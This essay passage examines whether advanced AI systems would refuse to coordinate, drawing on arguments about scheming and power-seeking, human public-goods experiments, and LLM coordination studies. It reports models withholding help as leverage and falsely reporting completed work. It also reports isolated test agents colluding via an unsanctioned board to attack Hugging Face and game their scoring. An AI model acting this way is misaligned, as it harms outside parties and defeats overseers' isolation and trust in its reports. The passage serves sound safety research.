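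Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The result depends on how you list the possibilities. Suppose an AI can accept or refuse each of 20 potential partners. It refuses everybody in only one of the 1,048,576 combinations, so the probability of complete refusal seems to be about one in a million. But if you list the number of partners it accepts, from 0 to 20, complete refusal is one possibility out of 21, or nearly 5%. Neither estimate uses any information about how the AI was trained.

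*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, makes this point with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than one side of a triangle with three equal sides whose corners touch the circle. The answer is one third if you randomly choose the two ends of the line, one half if you randomly choose a point along a radius, and one quarter if you randomly choose the line's midpoint. The question has no answer until somebody says how to choose the line. The essay compares this choice to that of a map projection, which can make Greenland look almost as big as Africa.

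Carlsmith preferred a more cautious argument, which he called "hazy" and admitted was "not especially principled". He argued that there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still do well in training, so without some reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope reply that many machine learning researchers have been drawn to an equally hazy argument that networks would do well in training and then fail on new examples, and that a great deal of evidence now shows its conclusion is false.

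In response, Carlsmith imagines guessing which restaurant a man called Bob went to without knowing his tastes. A cautious guesser might give a Chinese restaurant a substantial probability. Some guesses like this will be wrong, but Carlsmith asks what the guesser should have done instead. This seems a fair defence of taking an unfamiliar possibility seriously. But it doesn't help much once the guesser can ask Bob's friends where he usually eats, and AI developers can get similar evidence by studying how training changes their systems.

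In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and others tried to repair the argument by counting the possible settings of a network instead of the functions it could compute. This gives simple functions more weight. If a network's settings take up 100 bits and a rule fixes 40 of them, the other 60 can have any values, so about a billion billion combinations of settings follow that rule. Only 1,024 combinations follow a rule that fixes 90 bits. On this count, networks should often learn simple general patterns, as they do.

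Even if an AI learns a simple pattern, it may still not be the one the developer wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. A commenter used this example to argue that counting the strange things an AI could learn is a poor guide to what it does learn. The reply was that a much more capable AI could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so better examples might not correct its goal.

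The 2026 essay's author accepts that counting possible designs gives some evidence, but thinks it gives less the further the count is from how people actually train AI. The author suggests that hardly any of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist claim that evolution couldn't have found working proteins because so few of the possible ones work. Cooperation might also be rare among possible designs but common among those that training and competition produce.

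None of this shows that training will produce cooperative AI. Belrose and Pope estimate the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one, so they also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly when it saw an opportunity. An AI that always refused to coordinate wouldn't need this change, although its developers would be much more likely to notice its refusals and retrain it.

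Yudkowsky has since argued, with Nate Soares, that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they don't base this claim on evidence. The number of possible minds can't be that evidence, since that number would be the same whatever training method people used.

### Predicting what an unknown AI would choose

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues more carefully from possible goals to likely behaviour. He imagines an AI whose goals we don't know, and represents our ignorance by drawing its preferences at random. He assumes that no outcome has an advantage in the draw, that any pattern of preferences is possible, and that the AI will almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. He then asks which situations such an AI would choose to be in if it always maximises its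 expected utility.

If one situation lets the AI do everything that another would, and more, the AI is more likely than not to choose the first. This makes precise the idea that power is useful for most goals. But real choices usually involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that his assumptions don't always yield a prediction in such cases.

His proof uses an example with four outcomes. In one situation, the AI can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, with one sixth for each of the rest. The table shows the average value of each situation to two kinds of AI.

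| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The AI that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the one that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which situation an unknown AI would probably choose unless we know which kind is more common.

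Most agreements are choices of this sort. If one AI offered another computing power with no conditions, accepting would only add to what the second AI could do, so Tarsney's result suggests it would probably accept. But a binding promise never to attack removes some options in return for others. Whether an unknown AI would make that promise depends on its goals, what it gets in return and how likely an attack would be to succeed.

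The prediction is stronger for an AI with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. An AI with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. In a world of many powerful agents, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks that knowing power is useful may help us relatively little in predicting what an AI will do. Not knowing an AI's goals is therefore a better reason to worry about an AI that could defeat everybody else than to expect AIs of similar strength to refuse to coordinate.

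An AI might also like or dislike some actions for their own sake. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, we should treat an aversion to seeking power as just as likely as an attraction to it. By the same assumption, an AI is as likely to hate making deals as to love making them. But developers don't choose preferences at random, and customers who pay for an AI negotiator presumably want it to make some deals.

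Tarsney says it would be most interesting to calculate how likely an AI is to seek power when its chances of success are limited and it has much to lose by failing. He says this would require well-founded assumptions about where the AI's goals come from, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random. Calculating the probability that an AGI will refuse to coordinate would require the same kind of assumptions, along with estimates of what it could gain by refusing.

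## The argument from humans who do not cooperate

Some people think there is no need to imagine an intelligent agent that refuses to cooperate, because some humans already refuse. Humans have general intelligence, so even one who doesn't cooperate is enough to show that general intelligence doesn't guarantee cooperation.

The strength of the argument depends on what the people used as examples refuse to do. Everyone turns down some deals, so a person who refuses one is very weak evidence. A person who takes advantage of others whenever nobody can punish him is stronger evidence. The best example would be someone who never cooperates with anybody, but such a person is very hard to find.

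### Clever people with unpleasant goals

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong uses human examples to defend the orthogonality thesis. He begins with scientists, whose intelligence is not in doubt. He describes Darwin as very humanitarian, Edison as belligerent in business and Newton as vindictive. He adds a few who did evil, including Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with mail bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme during the Second World War. Armstrong takes these examples as a hint that high intelligence has little influence on ethics.

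He then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build one with any goal that some human has had. The simplest way would be to make a digital copy of that person's mind. Developers could also push a goal further than any human has taken it, for example by turning a vengeful person into an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to thwart one enemy, even after the enemy's death.

But Armstrong is writing about agents' ultimate goals, and people with terrible goals often cooperate well. Ishii needed a large staff. Armstrong mentions people who organise the logistics of genocide because it is their job. Even Kaczynski, who lived alone in a cabin, relied on postal workers to deliver his bombs. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his manifesto, and *The Washington Post* printed it. Armstrong expects almost any AI to find it useful to cooperate with others of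 similar ability, whatever its ultimate goals.

### Free riders in the laboratory

Experiments give more direct evidence about cooperation. Economists often use the public goods game, which is like the cap exchange with more players. Four people each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. For every token in the project, each player earns 0.4 tokens, whether or not they contributed.

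If all four players keep all their tokens, each ends up with 20. If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player gets 32. But if three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the fourth gets 44. Each token a player contributes costs that player 0.6 tokens and gives the other three a total of 1.2. A player who cares only about money therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

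In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play this game once. Each student stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, a random draw picked one student whose answers counted for real money, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen were free riders, who wrote zero in all 21 boxes. Another six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns. All the students had correctly answered ten questions about how the game worked, so the free riders probably understood it.

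A few free riders can greatly reduce contributions over repeated rounds. Suppose one free rider plays with three conditional cooperators, who each begin by giving 12 tokens and then match the average that the other three players gave in the previous round. Each cooperator sees two contributions of 12 and one of zero, so in the second round each gives 8. They give about 5 in the third round and less than 2 by the sixth. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that contributions in real groups decline in a similar way, and that they decline faster because most conditional cooperators give slightly less than the others.

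The sample was small, but the main result has held up well. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, which together had more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while people who gave generously whatever others did were very rare. In 2009, Herrmann and Thöni repeated Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment in Russia and found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of the other types.

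Kurzban and Houser (2005), in *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, also found distinct types of player. They concluded that the types in the group they studied formed a stable mixture, in which none does well enough to replace the others. A laboratory game can't show what happens over generations, but if their conclusion is right, selection may preserve a minority of free riders indefinitely instead of weeding them out.

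Some of the apparent cooperation may be confusion. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* discusses experiments in which people played against computers, so nobody else could benefit from their contributions. About half of them still behaved like conditional cooperators. In one of these experiments, the conditional cooperators were also more likely than the free riders to misunderstand the game. Confusion is probably not the main explanation, because most people who match others' contributions exactly stop doing so when the payoffs are changed so that matching a low contribution would leave everyone worse off. Confusion also casts more doubt on the evidence for cooperation than on the evidence for free riding. The existence proof depends on there being people who understand the game and still don't contribute, and such people seem to exist.

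### The same people under threat of punishment

Free riders who give nothing in one game may still cooperate in another. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) first sorted 184 people using contribution tables like those in the Zurich experiment. About 27% were free riders and 49% were conditional cooperators. Everyone then played the game once more, but only players in some groups could spend money to reduce each other's earnings.

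Without punishment, free riders contributed 1.85 units on average, compared with 7.39 for conditional cooperators. When punishment was possible, the free riders contributed nearly as much as the cooperators. Weber and colleagues argue that they did so because they feared punishment and expected others to give more too. The free riders probably had not become more generous.

The free riders also paid to enforce contributions to the common project, though they wouldn't pay for the project itself. Of those who met somebody who had given less than they had, 57% paid to punish that person, compared with 44% of conditional cooperators, a difference that could be due to chance. The punishers had nothing to gain, since the game was over.

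Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018), in *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, studied 628 people and found a closer link between cooperating and punishing. Most people who cooperated also punished, and most of the others did neither. But they too found a sizable group of free riders who punished those who gave little. Free riding in the laboratory therefore shows how a person behaves under particular rules, and is poor evidence that the person refuses to cooperate in general.

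That makes free riders much less useful as examples of an AI that never coordinates. They fit the earlier argument about incentives better, because they contribute when they have something to lose.

### Paying to punish cooperators

People who pay to hurt those who cooperate are harder to explain. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the public goods game for ten rounds in fixed groups. In one version, players could punish each other after every round by paying 1 token to take 3 away from another player.

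Students everywhere punished people who had given less than they had. In some cities, they also punished people who had given the same amount or more, and did so just as harshly. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and much more common in Athens and Muscat.

Punishment increased cooperation much more in some cities than in others. Students in Melbourne contributed an average of 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it, while students in Athens contributed 6.4 and 5.7. Punishment clearly or probably increased cooperation in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The cities with the most antisocial punishment also tended to have the lowest contributions.

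A player who pays 1 token to destroy 3 of somebody else's is doing the same thing as the two AI systems in the earlier example, which were trained to outscore each other. Some students may have been spiteful in this sense, caring more about being ahead than about how much they earned. But revenge is probably a more common reason. Players didn't know who had punished them, but those who gave the most were the most likely suspects. Across the whole sample, people who had lost more tokens to punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next. Others may have been trying, clumsily but without hostility, to get a fairly generous player to give even more.

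Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The students were similar in age and social background, so the differences between cities probably reflect what they had learned to expect from strangers more than how intelligent they were. This supports the claim that intelligence doesn't determine whether people cooperate. But it also suggests that their surroundings matter a great deal, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI systems cooperate by designing better rules.

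The evidence from humans gives less reason to hope that partners will keep AI systems in line without help. Punishment deters cheating only if it falls on the cheats. If AI agents also punished the agents that reported or penalised them, giving every agent the power to punish might achieve nothing.

### Callousness and mass murder

Psychopaths may seem to be better examples of people who do not cooperate. Psychologists use the term psychopathy for a group of traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt, often together with impulsiveness. A callous person has one less reason to cooperate, but may still keep an agreement out of self-interest. Impulsiveness is a bigger obstacle because it can make someone give too little weight to future benefits. In the earlier example of two AIs that could help each other repeatedly, helping was worthwhile only if the chance of meeting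 again was above one third. Similarly, someone who is certain to meet his partner again, but values the next meeting at only 30% of this one, will refuse to help.

An AI could be callous without being impulsive, and such an AI could keep its bargains until it no longer needed help. Psychopathic people who can't keep a bargain are therefore a poor model of the most dangerous kind of AI.

A few people have had goals that no trade could reconcile with everyone else's survival. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) mentions Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried in the 1980s and 1990s to develop or acquire weapons that could kill nearly all humans. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. It is hard to see what anyone could have offered the cult's leaders to satisfy them.

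The leaders wanted to destroy almost everyone, but they still had to cooperate with followers to raise money, make the gas and carry it onto the trains.

This need for helpers protects everyone else, because any helper may go to the police. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. If 20 copies of an AI did the same work but all made the same decision about reporting, the chance would be only 5%.

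A person acting alone avoids the risk of betrayal but can usually do less damage. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, which was horrific but no threat to humanity. Nielsen worries that science will keep increasing the damage that one person or a small group can do, and that superintelligent AI could speed this up. He adds that an AI that obeyed its user perfectly could be disastrous if the user were someone like the leader of Aum Shinrikyo. Such an AI would cooperate completely with its user while refusing to compromise with anyone else.

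### From people to AI

The human examples refute the claim that a generally intelligent agent must accept every deal that would benefit both sides. But none of them involves a person who cooperates with nobody. People depend on others from birth and learn even their language from them, so it would be very surprising if such a person existed.

The examples show that intelligent agents can cooperate within a small group and treat almost everyone outside it as an enemy. An AI that cooperated only with its own copies would follow the same pattern, and it could be just as bad for people as an AI that cooperated with nobody.

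Optimists can reply that their claim concerns systems far more capable than any human. People can't read each other's code or merge with a rival, and they often misjudge what the other side wants. The human examples may show only that people aren't clever enough to find a deal or make it binding. If so, these examples are little evidence against Dafoe's super-cooperative AGI hypothesis.

Another of Armstrong's arguments helps to answer this. He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Developers could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. That AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the one that best served its goal. The combined system would be superintelligent but still have the original goal. Anyone who thinks greater intelligence must change an AI's goals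 therefore has to explain why nobody could build this combination.

Suppose the human-level AI is as vengeful as the worst human. If it wants revenge only to discourage future attacks, the oracle may tell it that a treaty would work better, and it will sign one. If it wants its enemy's ruin for its own sake, the oracle will help it ruin the enemy. Greater intelligence can remove refusals that come from mistakes, but not those that come from a final goal. It may not help with free riding either. The oracle would tell a player who wanted to earn the most from a single anonymous public goods game to keep his tokens, unless it could devise a contract that bound everyone.

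Other differences between people and AI make the human examples less worrying. An AI need not share the human taste for revenge, and developers can test it many times before release and retrain it if it behaves badly. The proportions found in people also don't carry over to AI. For example, finding 13 free riders among 44 students in Zurich doesn't imply a 30% chance that an AGI will be a free rider.

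But people also have limits that an AI might not share. Most uncooperative people depend on the cooperation of others. In the public goods game, a free rider gets 44 tokens among three full contributors, but four free riders get only 20 each. A free rider therefore has reason to want others to keep cooperating. An AI could fill all four places with its own copies, have each contribute everything, and get 32 tokens per copy without any outside partner.

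Institutions also restrain uncooperative people. A swindler has only one body, which the police can lock up, and he needs other people to grow his food. An AI with copies in several countries would be much harder to contain, and it might learn to do without people.

Rarity also offers less protection against AI systems than against people. If one person in 100 million wanted to kill everyone, there would be about 80 such people in the world, and most of them would have no means of doing it. But one developer's mistake could make a strange goal common among AI systems because, as Armstrong points out, an AI with that goal can be copied millions of times.

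### Learning from human text

Armstrong expected the first human-level AIs to resemble people, because human minds are the only real model of general intelligence and human goals are the easiest for people to understand. Language models strengthen this argument, since developers train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which includes grudges, threats and broken promises as well as bargains. To predict what a vengeful person will write next, a model has to learn something about how vengeful people behave.

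Weber and colleagues found that people who reported more anger spent more on punishment, and that free riders got about as angry as conditional cooperators at people who had given less than they themselves had. A model has no evolved emotions to produce this reaction, but it can learn from text what angry people usually do, so it might copy revenge without feeling anything like anger.

On the other hand, text is a distorted record of how people behave. News and fiction dwell on betrayal, while hardly anyone writes about ordinary cooperation, such as strangers paying their fares. People probably also describe themselves as more generous than they are when money is at stake. A model learns from all of these writers, so it doesn't have to take on the character of any one of them. Developers then train it further to be helpful, which should make some human tendencies more common in its behaviour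 and others less common.

The range of human behaviour is therefore a better guide to what a language model could learn than to what it will usually do. Not every developer will try to suppress the worst behaviour, since a model that negotiates stubbornly can be profitable.

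## What current AI systems do when they must coordinate

Human behaviour suggests what a language model could learn, but researchers can also put trained models together and watch what they do. To show why a model failed to coordinate, an experiment has to distinguish between a model that was unable to, one that had no incentive to, and one that preferred not to. If two models share a goal and still fail, for example, they probably lack the skill.

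### Two agents writing one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well pairs of AI agents write software together. Each agent has to add a different feature to the same program. The two features are compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping parts of the code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's work. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test both features. The pair succeeds only if both work. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

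The benchmark has 652 such tasks. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two smaller Qwen models, all released in 2025. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing all the work. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

An agent had nothing to gain by spoiling its partner's work, so these results mostly measure inability to coordinate rather than refusal. The agents tried to coordinate, spending up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the new code should do.

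Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by hand and sorted the causes into three gaps:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't going to carry it out.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One said that it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program.
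- **Communication (26%).** Agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

The commitment gap differs from the problem Fearon described, in which a state breaks a promise because breaking it has become profitable. The agent that left out the check gained nothing from the omission. Letting its partner inspect the code would have helped more than a binding contract, which wouldn't have made the agent more competent. Khatua and colleagues also suspect that developers train models to doubt claims they can't verify, which makes it harder for the models to rely on a partner.

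Newer models still have some of these difficulties. *Relic* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks of the same kind. One agent working alone completed 26, while two agents completed 13. With Relic, a system for organising teams of agents, the two agents completed 28. Relic's developers ran this test themselves, and the difference between 26 and 28 is too small to mean much. But the rise from 13 to 28 suggests that better organisation can overcome much of the difficulty without any change to the model.

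*CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how well models plan physical tasks for teams, found a smaller decline. The average success rate across models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Letting the agents communicate generally helped, but not as much as giving a single planner everything the agents had observed. This fits Dai's view that AI systems would have something to gain by merging.

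### Notes that nobody asked for

Other models may be able to coordinate but do so only when told to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared store where they could leave information for a partner. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 of its trials, Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 50.

More advanced models were not consistently better at coordinating. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model than Astra, coordinated in 45 of 49 trials, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 40. In the main study, the models differed mostly in whether they wrote anything in the store, not in whether they read it. An agent that never leaves a note hasn't turned down a deal, and an instruction to leave one may be all it needs. Not writing looks more like a habit than an inability or a preference, and small differences in training could produce it.

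### Games in which refusing pays

In a social dilemma, a competent agent can have a reason not to cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without this power. Each agent got 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. With all seven agents in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, so it could earn more by free riding, as in the Zurich experiment.

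Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the researchers based theirs on. The other three conventional models averaged about 14 or 15. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens, and about 69% of its contributions were five tokens or fewer, while no conventional model ever contributed that few.

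In one of its explanations, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would allow it to "maximize my own payoff", which is the standard argument for free riding. The researchers had deliberately not told the models what to aim for, so the payoffs were a reason to free ride only because o1-mini took its own earnings as the goal. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the refusal was due to the incentives and how much to the model's own preference, and a different instruction might have changed the result.

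The evidence on whether better reasoning makes AI less cooperative is mixed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 and then 12.6. The last figure comes from a single run, in which nearly 30% of contributions were still five tokens or fewer. *CoopEval* (2026) found that some models without extended reasoning also failed to cooperate when nothing in the game encouraged them to. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, when it answered without reasoning, cooperated almost 100% of the time in a public goods game, however much of the game's history it could see. In some other games, though, models that didn't reason behaved very differently from one run to the next.

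A plausible explanation is that reasoning, like Armstrong's oracle, helps a model find the move that best serves whatever goal it has adopted. If so, reasoning should also help a self-interested model cooperate when the rules reward cooperation.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) put self-interested agents in a game where they had to move around a board, trade and bargain over scarce resources. Contracts improved on ordinary trading, and contracts that could be turned into formal programs worked best. The agents still struggled to coordinate reliably and efficiently, and how well the contracts worked depended on how they were enforced.

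Without such help, competition may make matters worse. When CoopEval simulated a population that adapted to the agents' results, the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o, disappeared, and all agents' payoffs fell. In this small example, selection removed the cooperative systems instead of the uncooperative ones.

### How much the prompt and the partner matter

A short instruction can change a model's behaviour more than replacing the model. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had four models produce aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and measured how often the strategies cooperated with each other. The table shows how often the first strategy in each pairing cooperated, for three of the pairings.

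| Model | Neutral with neutral | Aggressive with cooperative | Aggressive with aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 63% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 88% | 3% | 1% |

Every model cooperated most of the time unless the prompt called for aggression, so the low cooperation rates mainly reflect the experimenters' instructions. In this, the models resembled the faithful delegate that Dafoe described, whose willingness to cooperate depends on the person it represents. Cooperation also depends on the model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the aggressive instruction much less fully than the others.

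The cooperative strategies also responded to their partners. Claude 4.6's cooperative strategies cooperated 99% of the time with each other but only 30% of the time with aggressive ones, which cooperated with them at almost exactly the same rate. They behaved like the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment, so a cooperation rate measured with one partner is weak evidence of how a model would treat another.

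Even the language of the instructions can affect how much models cooperate. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had three models play ten rounds of a public goods game. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60%, then declined faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than in English. The rules and payoffs were the same in both languages, so it would be a mistake to treat either set of results as the models' true level of cooperativeness.

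*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds a similar lack of uniformity across providers and generations of models. In its games, which included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game, models increasingly agreed about how to compete but not about when to cooperate. Competitive games often have a best move that any good reasoner can find, but many cooperative games have several reasonable solutions, so two capable models can disagree, as Stastny and colleagues' simpler agents did.

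### Withholding help that costs nothing

The closest thing to a preference for not cooperating comes from an experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026). Ten copies of a model each held various pieces of information. To complete a task, an agent needed four pieces, most of which other agents held. It could ask for them, and an agent that sent a piece also kept it. Sending information carried no penalty, and every agent was instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

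A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for every missing piece, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17%, while o3-mini, a less capable model, completed 50%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated part of the exchange. In one version, the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, so poor results would suggest that the agents were unwilling to help. In the other, the system answered all the requests, so poor results would suggest that the agents lacked skill. The table gives each model's score as a percentage of the simple program's.

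| Model | Ordinary version | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 mini did badly in all three versions, so its main problem was a lack of skill. o3 did very well when it didn't have to answer requests and very badly when it did. About 39% of its private reasoning included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. o3 described one piece as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and the other agents were copies of itself.

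The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. Automating the requests should have made the task easier, but the model's score fell from 50% to 17%. In the ordinary version, it answered about 95% of requests. Automation may have changed how the model behaved, so its low score can't be attributed to unwillingness alone.

o3 probably wasn't trying to make the others fail, either. Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, when a completed task was worth $10,000. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of what the simple program achieved. If o3 had counted every dollar its partner gained as a 20-cent loss to itself, withholding a piece that held up a whole task would have been worth $2,000 to it, and the bonus would have been too small to make it share. Spelling out the steps of cooperation, without any bonus, also raised its output by 83%. o3 seems more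 likely to have mistaken a shared task for a negotiation, perhaps because so much human writing about exchanging valuable things describes bargaining.

This experiment is still evidence against the idea that intelligent systems will always take an easy opportunity to cooperate. General capability did not correlate significantly with performance on the shared task across the eight models tested. But with so few models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

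### When the systems coordinate too well

Some AI systems have coordinated when people would have preferred them not to. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Calvano and others in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without explicitly communicating.

For example, suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 until the rival responds. If the rival cuts its price the next day and keeps it low, the first seller gains 5 once and loses 4 every day afterwards. A program that adjusts its prices by trial and error can learn that undercutting doesn't pay. The two programs then keep prices high at the customers' expense, without either making an offer or a promise. Incentives that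 make one system refuse to cooperate in a single game can therefore lead another to collude when the game is repeated.

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

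METR found that the 700 agents that joined the attack were the vast majority of those using the board at the time, so many of the other 500 had probably stopped running or hadn't yet arrived, rather than refused. Of 533 agents already active there before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. METR describes one agent that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another that held back from one harmful step but continued with the rest.

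Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the others, and METR didn't notice any of them free riding. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and warns that the tools were often unreliable, so the exact numbers may be off. But coordination on this scale makes it hard to argue that current AI systems are simply bad at working together.

The agents were newer than those in CooperBench, and some had enough computing time to run for days. Their work also tolerated more failure. Two programmers fail if their code doesn't fit together, whereas a discovery posted on a message board helps everyone even if most attempts fail. If each of 700 agents had only a 1% chance of finding something useful, the chance of at least one success would be about 99.9%.

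Many of the agents also shared a problem, because their tasks were impossible to complete as intended and they were looking for a way around the scoring. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that they would have made deals with agents whose goals opposed theirs. It does show that AI systems can coordinate while disregarding what people want, so a high rate of cooperation among them isn't necessarily reassuring.

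### From these systems to later ones

Unlike the argument from possible designs, the experiments provide evidence about systems that people actually trained. Developers have unintentionally produced models that free ride, break promises and withhold help they could give at no loss to themselves. A forecast that training will reliably remove such behaviour therefore needs more support than the fact that cooperation is usually useful. But none of these models resembles an AI that refuses every deal, because they all cooperate in some circumstances, and a clearer instruction, a small payment or a contract is often enough to make them cooperate more.

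The experiments are a poor basis for estimating how often future systems will refuse to coordinate. Nearly all the models tested are language models trained on human text and then as assistants. A future AI trained mainly by competing against other systems might behave very differently. Many of the experiments also use copies of a single model. If ten copies of o3 withhold information from one another, that is much closer to one observation about o3 than to ten independent observations about AI.

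These experiments also don't test the strongest version of the optimists' case, which is about mature systems that can inspect each other, make binding promises or merge. Most of the models could do none of these things, so their failures don't rule out later systems cooperating extremely well. The success of contracts in a game also doesn't prove that such systems will find contracts they can trust outside one.

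The stakes were also very low. A model that free rides in a public goods game loses some imaginary tokens, but nobody shuts it down or stops trading with it. Someone who expects incentives to restrain AI could fairly object that the models faced only small penalties. The low stakes also make good behaviour less reassuring, because sharing tokens in a game is little evidence of what a model would do if it could take everything.

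## What follows for risk analysis

An AI that never coordinates is possible, but nobody can yet say how likely one is. Leaving it out of a risk analysis amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which is a strong claim about something nobody has measured. Giving it 50% because the probability is unknown would be just as arbitrary. It makes more sense to start with a wide range of probabilities and check whether any decision would change within that range.

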